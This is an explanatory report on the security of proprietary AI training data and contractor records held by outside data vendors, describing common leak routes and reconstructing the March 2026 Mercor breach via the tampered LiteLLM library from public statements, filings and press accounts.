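# Security of proprietary AI training data held by outside vendors

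## What data vendors hold and who looks on from outside

A data vendor is an outside company that produces, labels, buys or stores training data for its clients, the AI developers. It recruits and pays contractors (doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers) to write, grade and label the material. A vendor therefore stores both its clients' unpublished training data and its contractors' personal records, and a breach (unauthorised access to data or copying of it) can expose both at once. The main example is the March 2026 breach at Mercor, a San Francisco vendor valued at $20 billion that November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

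### Why developers buy data

Developers first trained language models on text scraped from the web. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that developers used up most of that text many training runs ago, and that models still reason poorly in fields with few good written examples. Much of what a radiologist or a tax lawyer knows was never on the public web, so developers pay such experts to write it down.

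Reinforcement learning adds to the demand because it needs a steady supply of tasks. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that most of these tasks have to be built from scratch. A developer could hire its own experts, but vendors are quicker because "they have the guys", as one founder told Barber and Denain. The pair gathered the views of 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

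### The kinds of training material

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a client wants its model to answer questions about commercial leases.

The client or the vendor first writes a few pages of project instructions for the contractors. Contractors must write questions that a property manager might really ask, each with an answer that depends on two passages far apart in the file. They must discard any question that the client's current model gets right more than half the time. An answer loses marks if it cites a clause that is not in the lease.

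For example, a property lawyer working as a contractor writes a prompt asking whether a tenant may sublet the second floor to its sister company. The lawyer's answer is yes, with thirty days' notice, because clause 14 of the lease forbids subletting without consent but a later amendment lifts the ban for affiliates. Developers use such prompt and answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples.

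For a preference ranking, the lawyer reads two answers from the model and marks the better one. A single choice carries little information, but a developer can use many thousands of them to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its predictions as scores.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a model's answer. For a question about a contract, for example, a lawyer might give four points for finding clause 14, three for the amendment, two for the notice period and one for plain wording, and take off three for an invented clause. Another model can then use the rubric to score any number of answers without the lawyer.

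The RL environment is the largest piece. Barber and Denain define it as the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do; a task adds a prompt and a grader. Here the environment might be a mock document store with forty files, in which the amendment sits in a folder of old letters. The model searches, opens files and answers. Suppose it makes four attempts, which score 9, 4, 4 and 3 on the rubric. The average is 5, so the scores relative to the average are +4, −1, −1 and −2, and training makes the steps of the first attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from the task. This is a simplified account of the core of GRPO, a widely used algorithm.

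Real environments follow the same pattern on a larger scale. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes a vendor that builds a clone of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write the rubric for a good slide deck. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A plain copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack.

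### Three layers of secret

The material that data vendors hold can reveal three different things, so an outsider who hears that "training data" has leaked should ask which of them the thief has.

The first is the data itself: the lease, the question, the answer, the rubric, and the mock document store. Anyone with a working copy can train on it.

The data can also reveal the client's method, meaning what the client selects for and how it grades. One rubric reveals little, but someone who read a few hundred alongside the project instructions would learn how hard the client likes its tasks, which errors it punishes and how it keeps models from cheating the grader. In the lease example, they would also learn where the client's current model fails, since contractors threw out every task it could already do. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets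 at risk* (2026), the method was a more serious loss than the data in the Mercor case, because a competitor can rebuild a dataset more easily than a methodology.

Vendors also hold information about the client's plans. A rival can learn which skills the client is buying, and how urgently, from a bare list of projects with headcounts and deadlines. A thief could find this in a project tracker or a chat channel, without any training files. Developers seem to care about this risk, as Barber and Denain list the confidentiality of training priorities among the reasons for keeping the work in-house.

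The data, or at least the tasks in it, probably loses its value fastest. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one said that a developer might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent. Stronger general models also make old purchases easy to replace, which is why, in ChinaTalk's account, vendors hurry to sell a product to as many customers as they can. But a task that the leading developer has outgrown may still suit one a year behind, and the environment around the tasks lasts longer than they do (Kourabi and Patel say that developers buy a cloned website once and reuse it for later models). Plans keep their value until the product ships and everyone can see the new skill. The method should keep its value longest because it also applies to tasks that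 nobody has written yet, though no source has measured this.

### Contractor records

Vendors hold a lot of personal data about the people they pay. One lawsuit against Mercor alleges that the company collected applicants' background details, interview recordings and biometric data, and monitored contractors' computers, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Mercor called the accusations speculative. The Next Web reports that court filings and the attackers' claims also mention identity documents and Social Security numbers.

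Vendors collect much of this data for ordinary reasons. A client that pays for a cardiologist wants proof that the expert is one. Several vendors began as job-matching or AI interviewing firms, so recorded interviews were part of their business from the start. Vendors also need legal names, tax numbers and bank details to pay their experts. Monitoring is one way to address a concern that a researcher raised with Barber and Denain about how a vendor knows that its experts aren't pasting in a chatbot's output.

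Vendors also collect identity data to guard against fraud. Five former Mercor employees told Forbes of suspicions, dating back to November 2024, that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities, in some cases on projects for American AI developers (Forbes Hrvatska, *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*). One former employee described a candidate's video interview that showed what looked like an office, with several people in the background wearing identical headsets. A second candidate's video showed the same room from another angle. Mercor then tested several identity-checking systems and set up an anti-fraud team, and it now uses an outside firm, Persona. These measures keep impostors away from clients' secrets, but they leave the vendor or its supplier with more passports and facial images to protect.

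### Other companies' internal records

During 2026 vendors also began holding the emails, chats, documents and code of businesses that have nothing to do with AI. These records contain much of the disorder of a real company. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Wired that experts simulating office tasks had failed to capture that disorder, according to Infobae's summary of the report.

Failed start-ups were early sellers of internal data. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, cites a Forbes report that SimpleClosure, a firm that winds companies down, had arranged nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Working companies now sell too. The vendor Micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on internal records within a year and pays $100,000 to $2 million for a mid-sized company's records, according to a Business Insider report cited by Inc. Russia.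 Under one scheme, Micro1 processes the raw records to protect privacy and licenses the result to developers. Under another, it gives the company an unfinished AI agent and collects feedback on the agent's work. Under the third, it takes a snapshot of a company's data on a chosen date and delivers it as a simulation in which a model can practise.

The largest public example is Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million, while Mercor bid $7.5 million. IBTimes UK's *Flight Attendants' Union Objects to Google's Purchase of Spirit Airlines' Employee Data* summarises court filings that describe roughly 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 516 code repositories. The sale excluded passenger profiles but included staff records. Law360's *Unions Drop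 Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that unions objected, then withdrew their objections after winning limits on the data and safeguards for removing identities.

Nobody has a firm figure for the size of this market. Micro1's chief executive estimated all spending on AI data at $40 billion to $50 billion a year, a figure Wired could not verify. The research firm Gartner forecasts only $6.48 billion for 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*.

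The trade means a breach could also harm people who never dealt with the vendor. How badly depends on whether the records are cleaned before the vendor gets them. Foody says that Mercor removes personal data before it receives the records, while Micro1 receives the raw files under its first scheme. But a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supported the unions, warned that ordinary work messages mention medical appointments and family trouble, which no list of names and numbers will catch.

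### Shared vendors, exclusive sales and in-house work

Competing AI developers often buy from the same data vendor, so one intrusion there can expose the secrets of several rivals. Makers of foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, supplied about 91 per cent of Mercor's $614 million gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

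Clients have taken the risk seriously, at least when they could identify a specific threat. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, then one of the largest vendors, for $14.3 billion. Dataconomy (2025) reports that other developers feared Meta would see their research data, though Scale denied this. Kourabi and Patel say that several of these developers mostly stopped using Scale. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that business moving from Scale to Mercor, another shared vendor, partly explains why Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million by September.

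Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that build RL environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A breach at one of these small firms would affect few clients, but a firm that size is unlikely to have much of a security team.

Contracts offer some protection, since a vendor can promise an environment exclusively to one client instead of selling it to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five. It provides less secrecy than that price suggests, because the vendor's staff remember which graders failed and which tasks worked. ChinaTalk argues that this know-how reaches the next client, including Chinese developers, even when the product itself cannot. An exclusive contract also does not by itself remove the vendor's own copy from its servers. Non-exclusive sale complicates any later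 accusation of theft, since a rival that has the same tasks may have bought them.

Some clients manage data work on their own platforms or hire their own staff to do it. Kourabi and Patel describe Feather, OpenAI's private platform for contractors, and report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to rely less on vendors. xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Anthropic has built a platform for dealing with its many vendors, which may or may not limit what those vendors keep. When a vendor breach involves a client, the client's exposure therefore depends on which of its work was on the vendor's systems.

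### Three outside observers

Outsiders see different parts of a vendor's operations. The client knows what it ordered, what it received and which of its systems the vendor could access. After a breach, it can question the vendor directly, and its contract may give it the right to see logs or conduct an audit. It normally cannot see a rival's projects on the same servers.

Contractors see a project's instructions, tasks and chat channels, along with any documents and recordings the vendor required from them. That can be enough to recognise a leaked file as genuine. They often cannot say whose secret it was, because Mercor did not tell them whose AI they were training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which cites New York Magazine.

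The public, including journalists and policy analysts, has company statements, court filings, legally required notices and any samples the thieves choose to show. Mercor told TechCrunch that it would communicate with customers and contractors directly "as appropriate", so those two groups may have letters that the public never sees. Kannegieter, writing as a member of the public soon after the breach, could not tell how much annotated data or process knowledge had leaked, as opposed to data about the experts. He added in a footnote that other, more sophisticated hackers might also be after the same files, but called this speculative because he was an outsider.

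## How training material and contractor records get out

Training material and contractor records can leave a data vendor through a file that anyone with the link can open, a stolen login, a tampered software library, an employee who takes documents to a new job, or a contractor who copies the work. These routes differ in how much a thief can take and what trace remains. Some losses lead to a lawsuit or a public warning, and others may never be noticed.

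### Why the work is hard to secure

Contractors have to see the training material they work on, whereas millions of people can use an AI model without receiving the model file. A contractor grading an answer needs to see the answer, the prompt and the rubric, and usually the project instructions too. A vendor can split a project so that each contractor sees only a few tasks. The instructions are harder to split because everyone has to grade in the same way, and they reveal the most about the client's method.

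Many people need this access. Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant. They work remotely, and many stay for only one project. Futurism, citing New York Magazine, describes contracts that often end without warning. Each time a contract ends, the vendor has to close accounts and lock shared folders, and a vendor that starts and stops projects at short notice is likely to miss some.

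Even if each contractor is unlikely to lose control of a login, a vendor with a workforce of this size is almost certain to have some stolen. If one contractor in 1,000 lost control of a login each year (an invented rate), a vendor with 30,000 contractors could expect about 30 stolen logins a year. Most would give access to only one project, but the vendor would have to detect and disable every one.

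### Files open to anyone with the link

The simplest leak comes from a document shared by link. A project manager writes the instructions in an online document and has to share it with several thousand contractors, a group that changes every week. To avoid adding each person, the manager lets anyone who has the link open the document without a password. The link is too long and random to guess, but contractors paste it into chats and emails, and they still have it after they leave.

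Scale AI used Google Docs that anyone with the link could open in its work for some of its largest clients. In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 of these documents, as Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Contractors told Business Insider that the system was "incredibly janky".

At least seven of the documents were confidential Google manuals with instructions for contractors on dealing with particular faults of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as its trouble with complex questions. They would have shown a competitor where the model was weak and what Google was doing about it. Scale had tried to hide which client each project belonged to, but some files still carried Google's branding.

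The Meta files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech and standards for how expressive that speech should be. Other documents described at least ten xAI projects. One, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant to improve a chatbot's conversation on a wide range of topics. A careless setting at one vendor had exposed the work of three competing developers.

The documents also exposed Scale's contractors. Spreadsheets listed personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Other files recorded pay disputes and named people whom Scale had banned by mistake. According to Ticong, thousands of contractors were affected.

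Anyone with the link could edit some of the files as well as read them. A stranger could have changed the instructions, and contractors would then have unknowingly produced bad training data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a more direct form of this attack, known as data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the labels on training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. Nobody has reported such an attack at Scale.

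Scale said it was investigating and that it had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. Months later, there was still no indication of a breach, according to Briefly's *Dealmaking in the AI age is tricky*, which draws on Business Insider.

The case proves that outsiders could read the files, because the reporters did. It does not show that a rival or a criminal found the links, or that anyone copied the files to use them.

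But the lack of any sign of a breach is only weak reassurance, because someone can open a public link without bypassing any security. Google Docs generally shows visitors who have not signed in as anonymous, so even with a full record of visits, Scale might have been unable to tell a competitor from a contractor reading at home. Edits are easier to trace, since the version history records what changed and when.

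The departure of clients from Scale that summer does not point to a theft either. OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale before the documents story appeared, and a spokesperson said the process had begun before Meta's investment, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Contractors are most likely to spot an open file because they can see that the link works without a login, so journalists can learn about and check this kind of exposure fairly easily. Any earlier copying is much harder to discover.

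### Stolen credentials

A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a key that one program uses to reach another, or a cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in. A thief can get a password by luring someone to a fake login page. Malicious software on a home computer can copy both saved passwords and cookies. A stolen cookie is especially useful because the website treats the thief's browser as already logged in and may not ask for a password or a code from a phone.

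The thief then logs in and copies whatever the account can open. A contractor's account might hold a few dozen tasks and a chat channel. An engineer's key to the vendor's cloud storage might give access to every client's projects and the folder of passport scans. An outsider who hears that a login was stolen therefore knows very little about what was exposed until the vendor says whose login it was.

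In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to get into the accounts of many customers of the cloud data company Snowflake, including Ticketmaster and AT&T. They did not have to break into Snowflake's own systems. A data vendor that stores its files with a cloud company can lose them the same way.

Theft through a stolen account leaves records, but they are under a legitimate user's name. The vendor's security staff have to look for unusual activity, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a download far larger than the job requires. This works only if the vendor kept the logs, and many services delete them after a set period. The account's owner may notice first if the service sends an alert about a new device. A client will normally see nothing unless the stolen account was on its own platform.

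The public tends to hear about a data theft when the thief wants money. Extortion groups steal data and demand payment not to publish or sell it, and they benefit from publicity because it puts pressure on the victim. A thief who wants to train a model on the data has good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Tampered software libraries

Programmers usually install libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain, and those libraries install further libraries. In a software supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches victims through a tampered program or library that the victims install.

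An intruder first has to get a tampered version of a software library to the place where programmers download the real one. The intruder can do this by taking over the maintainer's account or breaking into the automated system that builds the library's releases. A vendor's computer then fetches the tampered version in a routine update. The hostile code runs with the same access as the vendor's own program, collects any keys it can reach and sends them to the intruder.

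Smith and Ingram describe an attack from late 2022 that used a counterfeit package instead of a break-in. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, publishes experimental builds that rely on a package called torchtriton, which was hosted in PyTorch's own index. An attacker uploaded a different package under the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python code. When both indexes were available, the installer used PyPI by default, so people who asked for the genuine package got the attacker's. A program inside it gathered usernames, network addresses, the contents of the user's home directory and the machine's environment variables, which are settings where programmers often store keys.

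The attacker did not have to choose a victim or know anything about the companies that installed the package. That is a large part of the danger for data vendors, which use the same software as everyone else in AI. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects commonly used to build AI systems. Together, the projects name 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rises to 11,508 with the packages that those dependencies need. No vendor's staff could read all that code, and a tampered release of any one package could reach the vendor.

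Model files can carry hostile code too. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The models were saved in a format that can run code as soon as a program opens the file. A vendor that downloads open models to test whether its tasks are hard enough takes on this risk.

A tampered library leaves better public evidence than a stolen password. The package has a version number and a publication date, and outside researchers can analyze it and warn its users. A vendor can then check its installation records for that version. But the public usually learns that a particular company installed the package only if the company or the thief says so, as when Mercor linked its March 2026 breach to LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models.

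The thief's next step is also harder to see. They still have to use the stolen keys to get into a system, and from that point the intrusion looks like any other login with stolen credentials.

### Employees who leave with documents

A vendor's project managers, engineers and sales staff open clients' documents as part of their jobs, and any of them can copy a folder to personal storage in a few minutes before leaving for a competitor.

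In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 customer strategy papers and other documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor, according to Claims Journal (2025). Scale also alleges that he met Mercor's chief executive while still working for Scale.

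Many of the documents allegedly concerned one large client, which the complaint calls "Customer A". According to Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets*, Scale claims that Ling approached this client on Mercor's behalf before he left Scale, and arranged calls to pitch Mercor's services for business worth millions of dollars. Press accounts of the complaint mention strategy papers and product information but no prompts or rubrics. If Scale's account is right, a rival would have gained knowledge of a client's plans more than material for training a model.

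Neither Mercor nor Ling denies that Ling had Scale documents. Surya Midha, a co-founder of Mercor, said Ling had told the company about old files in his personal drive. Midha said Mercor had never opened the drive, had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have Ling destroy the files. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's objection that this would destroy key evidence, and its claim that Mercor's lawyer had conceded that Ling was working on the same client's account.

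Ling wrote online that he had never used the files and meant no harm. He added that Scale had asked him not to do anything with them, according to Briefly's *Bay Area AI companies embroiled in trade secrets fight*. The parties disagree about why he had the documents and whether anyone at Mercor benefited from them.

Scale asked the court for damages, the return of the documents and an order barring Mercor from using them. The current status of the case is unclear. As of May 2026, Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) listed only one story, about the filing.

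Copying of this kind usually leaves records on the employer's systems and the employee's own devices, and deleting the files may not remove all of those records. xAI made a similar claim in 2025 against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, xAI alleges that Li deleted files to hide what he had done, and that forensic checks later found more xAI material on his devices.

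A theft can go unnoticed if nobody thinks to look for it. The car-parts maker Valeo discovered one by luck. One of its engineers had moved to Nvidia in 2021, and the two companies were working together on a project for Mercedes-Benz. During a video call, Valeo's staff recognised their own source code, word for word, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). A vendor might not recognise a stolen rubric, because a former worker's new employer can reword the grading criteria.

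Outsiders mostly learn about such cases when the former employer sues, and the suit may end before much evidence comes out. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for the second time. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Such a dismissal depends on what the complaint alleged, so it leaves open whether any files changed hands.

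A vendor also has a commercial reason not to sue when the missing documents belong to a client, since the complaint would make the loss public to all its other clients. The client may find out on its own. If Scale's account is right, a man who still worked for Scale pitched Mercor to Customer A.

### Contractors who copy or resell the work

A contractor can take material without any access beyond what the job requires. The property lawyer in the earlier lease example could paste the question and rubric into a private file, or photograph the screen with a phone, which would leave no trace on the computer. Each contractor sees only a small part of a project, so a buyer would need many of them to get a whole dataset, but might need only one with a copy of the instructions to learn how the client grades answers.

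A contractor who works for two vendors could also sell both the same task with a few words changed. Each vendor's client would then wrongly believe that its task was exclusive, even though no file had leaked from either vendor. *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that plaintiffs suing Mercor allege it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor disputes the claims. Reuse by contractors could explain how such material reached Mercor, but the article does not say how the plaintiffs think it got there.

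Vendors also have trouble knowing who their contractors are. An identity check at sign-up only verifies who opened the account. A contractor who passes the vetting can later sell or rent the account to someone who would have failed it, and that person then reads the client's tasks under the contractor's name. An impostor may also pass the vetting with stolen identity papers. Former Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of doing this.

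Scale struggled to control who worked on Google's Gemini models. Inc., a business magazine, reported from internal documents that unqualified contractors had submitted large amounts of poor work on the project, according to Techmeme's *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*. This is evidence of weak vetting, not theft, but those contractors had still seen Gemini tasks.

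A false identity leaves traces, such as logins from two distant countries on the same day or a face that doesn't match the recorded interview. The quality of the work may also change suddenly when an account changes hands. These signs are visible mainly to the vendor, and a vendor short of experts may not look closely at an account that produces acceptable work.

Monitoring software might record a contractor moving a file to a personal drive, but it cannot detect a phone photographing the screen. Mercor allegedly uses such software on its contractors, and the plaintiffs also allege that it shares the results with clients, PYMNTS reports. The software also creates a new store of confidential material, because screenshots taken while a contractor works will often show the client's task. The plaintiffs say the Mercor breach exposed such screenshots. If so, the thief could have obtained contractors'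 private details and parts of clients' projects from the same images.

### Traces and the chance of public notice

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the cases above, not a measured rate.

| Route | Traces left | Who might notice | Chance that the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| File open to anyone with the link | Sharing settings and a history of edits, but often no names of readers | Contractors who have the link, and journalists they talk to | Fairly high for the exposure, low for any copying |
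| Stolen credentials | Logins and downloads under a real user's name | The vendor's security staff or the owner of the account | Low, unless the thief demands money or the vendor has to notify people |
| Tampered software library | A dated release, installation records and connections to unfamiliar addresses | Security researchers and the library's maintainers | High for the library, much lower for each company that installed it |
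| Departing employee | Download records, and copies on personal drives and devices | The former employer, or a client that receives a pitch | Moderate if the former employer sues, otherwise low |
| Contractor who copies or resells work, or uses a false identity | Login records and monitoring data, but nothing on the computer if the contractor used a phone | The vendor, or a client that recognises its own tasks elsewhere | Very low |

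## Reconstructing a reported breach: Mercor, March 2026

An intruder got into Mercor in March 2026 through a tampered copy of LiteLLM. Most other public information about the breach comes from people with something to gain. Mercor wants to keep its clients, the thieves want money, the plaintiffs' lawyers want damages, and LiteLLM's founders want programmers to trust their library again. An outsider can still learn a lot by asking who made each statement and when, what they stood to gain, and whether they were in a position to know.

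The best starting sources are two documents Mercor issued on 25 June 2026, a public statement and a letter to affected contractors. Mercor had finished its investigation by then, and nobody outside the company had better access to its logs. Plaintiffs could use any false statement in either document against Mercor in court. Its admissions are therefore strong evidence, but its reassurances are weaker because vague wording can calm readers without being false.

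### Mercor's statement and letter

Mercor (2026) confirmed in a public statement that the LiteLLM attack had affected it in late March. It wrote that of the "nearly five million experts" on its platform, "only a very limited subset had sensitive information affected", and that it had found no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. It said the impact on customer information was also "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms.

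Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the letter published by the state of Massachusetts, tells recipients that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data from them. The statement includes neither fact. Each recipient's letter also lists the types of their data that the intruder took, but the published copy leaves that space blank.

The letter also mistakenly describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy, a different program in the same chain of attacks. This small error doesn't cast doubt on the dates, but the letter is unreliable on the technical details of the attack.

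Mercor wrote in both documents that it had detected the activity quickly, but gave no date of discovery. If the intruder got in on 24 March and Mercor noticed only on 30 March, the dwell time (the time between entry and discovery) was six days. It may have been shorter, since a company can spot an intruder and still need days to shut every account. Mercor lists round-the-clock monitoring by an outside service among the steps it has taken since the breach, which suggests that its systems were not monitored around the clock in March.

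Mercor's phrase "a very limited subset" is hard to interpret without a number. The first contractor lawsuit, filed on 1 April, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. Forty thousand is 0.8 per cent of five million, so Mercor's description and the plaintiff's figure could both be true. But the five million must include many people who never worked for Mercor, since it hired only about 30,000 contractors in 2025. Forty thousand would be a far larger share of the people who did work for it.

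Mercor does not define "sensitive" either. If the word covers passport scans and Social Security numbers but not names, email addresses and CVs, the statement could be true even if the intruder took those other details about many more people. Mercor's assurance that the breach affected no employee data does not cover contractors, who are not employees.

Mercor said that two security firms, Mandiant and Latacora, helped it investigate, and that it also worked with industry peers and law enforcement. Mandiant belongs to Google, whose DeepMind laboratory is a Mercor client. There is no public evidence that this relationship influenced the findings, but another client might reasonably ask who saw its files. No full forensic report from either firm is public, so outsiders have only Mercor's summary of the findings.

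### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

The intruder reached Mercor through other companies' software. Attackers first tampered with Trivy, a program that scans code for security weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, and Mercor used LiteLLM.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, a few days later, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer gave their understanding of the next step (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). They believed their automated release system had fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the tampered one. That system also held the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, and the scanner could read them. On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to publish two tampered versions on PyPI, the Python package index.

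Dholakia and Jaff had an incentive to present the attack as external. But their account is more credible because they also admitted three weaknesses of their own: an unpinned Trivy version, long-lived credentials, and a release system whose parts all shared one environment. They had brought in Mandiant to confirm the source of the attack, so the same firm worked for both LiteLLM and Mercor.

The tampered versions searched each computer for credentials, including cloud account keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), people who used its official packaged server or its cloud service, or who had kept an older version, were not affected. A vendor's use of LiteLLM therefore did not prove that it had lost anything, but Mercor itself admitted that it was affected.

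Someone then used stolen credentials to enter Mercor's systems. Hartman (2026) wrote in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, an update for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, that the intruder reportedly used a Tailscale login. Tailscale gives staff a private connection to their company's internal systems. Mercor has not confirmed this detail in its statement or letter, but it would fit the other reported events, since the tampered library was built to collect logins of that kind.

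The timing fits too. Hartman summarises an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that the attackers began exploring other victims' cloud systems within 24 hours of checking that stolen credentials worked. An intruder working at that speed could have been inside Mercor on 24 March or the day after.

#### How long the tampered versions were available

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the tampered versions were available. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. By PyPI's timing, the first user reported the package 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, well past LiteLLM's 40 minutes.

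The number of downloads gives a rough check on how long the tampered versions were available. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes and 258,000 in 152 minutes. The longer period is much more plausible, because 119,000 is a little under half of 258,000, and many programmers fix the version they install and would not have received the new one. PyPI also runs the index and has its records.

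The difference matters because a company that searched its installation records for only the first 40 minutes could miss an infection and leave stolen keys in use. LiteLLM itself told users to check everything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, a longer period than its own timeline gave.

Some accounts also give the wrong date for the LiteLLM attack. The Next Web puts it on 27 March, as does Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), a notice from a law firm seeking clients among the people affected. Hartman gives 27 March as the day of the disclosure about telnyx, another package that the attackers tampered with, so the two events may have been confused. The mistake could mislead even a careful reader, because if the LiteLLM attack had happened on 27 March, an intruder who was in Mercor's systems from 24 March must have got in some other way. With the correct date, nothing in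 the letter suggests an earlier break-in. Reports of a LiteLLM compromise on 21 October 2026 concern a separate event, which appears in LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026).

Mercor described itself in April as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. That number is plausible, since the security company Corgea (2026) relays an August estimate that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed. But "exposed" means only that an organisation may have installed a tampered version of LiteLLM, and nobody has shown that thousands of companies lost several terabytes each. Mercor's phrase therefore gives no information about the theft of its own data.

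### The thieves' four terabytes

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes (TB) of data from Mercor. Hartman lists a 211-gigabyte (GB) user database, 939 GB of source code, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. These add up to 4.15 TB, which matches the claimed total to within rounding, but an invented inventory would probably add up too.

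Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate, because a larger theft puts more pressure on the victim and attracts more buyers. It also had to prove that it had data, so it published samples. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that TechCrunch found what appeared to be Slack data and internal support tickets, and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

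The samples support only part of the claim. Two videos suggest that the thieves had some recordings, but don't show that they had 3 TB. None of the published descriptions of the samples mentions a passport, a user database or any source code. The Slack messages and tickets don't clearly belong to any of the thieves' three categories, so the breakdown may leave out some of what they took. In April Mercor confirmed neither the authenticity nor the scale of the leak, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Mercor's June letter confirmed that the intruder had downloaded personal data, but gave no amount.

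Outsiders can test the claim a little further by estimating how many interviews would fit in 3 TB. Nolan equates 1 TB with about 1,000 hours of video, so 3 TB would hold about 3,000 hours, or 9,000 interviews if each lasted 20 minutes. Heavier compression could fit in several times as many, but not five million, which would leave only about 600 kilobytes for each interview. Even if the thieves told the truth about the video, most people registered with Mercor did not have an interview stolen. On this point, the thieves' claim is compatible with Mercor's "very limited subset".

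The user database is different because text takes up little space. Divided among five million people, 211 GB comes to about 42 kilobytes each, enough for contact details and a long CV. The database could therefore hold a basic record of everyone on the platform, or much fuller records of fewer people. If Lapsus$ described it honestly, the thieves could have some data on far more people than received letters.

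The 939 GB of source code is also oddly large for a company founded in 2023, and the folder may well have held other things. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, calls this part "source code and internal systems data", which could mean logs, backups or almost anything else. RL environments are partly code, so it could include clients' training material even though the label doesn't mention any. This is a guess based on the size and the label, as no reporter has described the contents.

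Reporters' descriptions of the samples are an acceptable source for reconstructing the breach, though a poorer one than the stolen files. Downloading those files would be wrong because they may contain people's passports and interviews, and each new copy adds to the harm.

The claim that Mercor paid a ransom remains unverified. Mercor mentions neither a demand nor a payment in its statement or its letter, and none of the news reports discussed here confirms one. A victim's name may disappear from a leak site because the victim paid, but also because the thieves found a private buyer or lost control of the site.

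### Original statements and repeated ones

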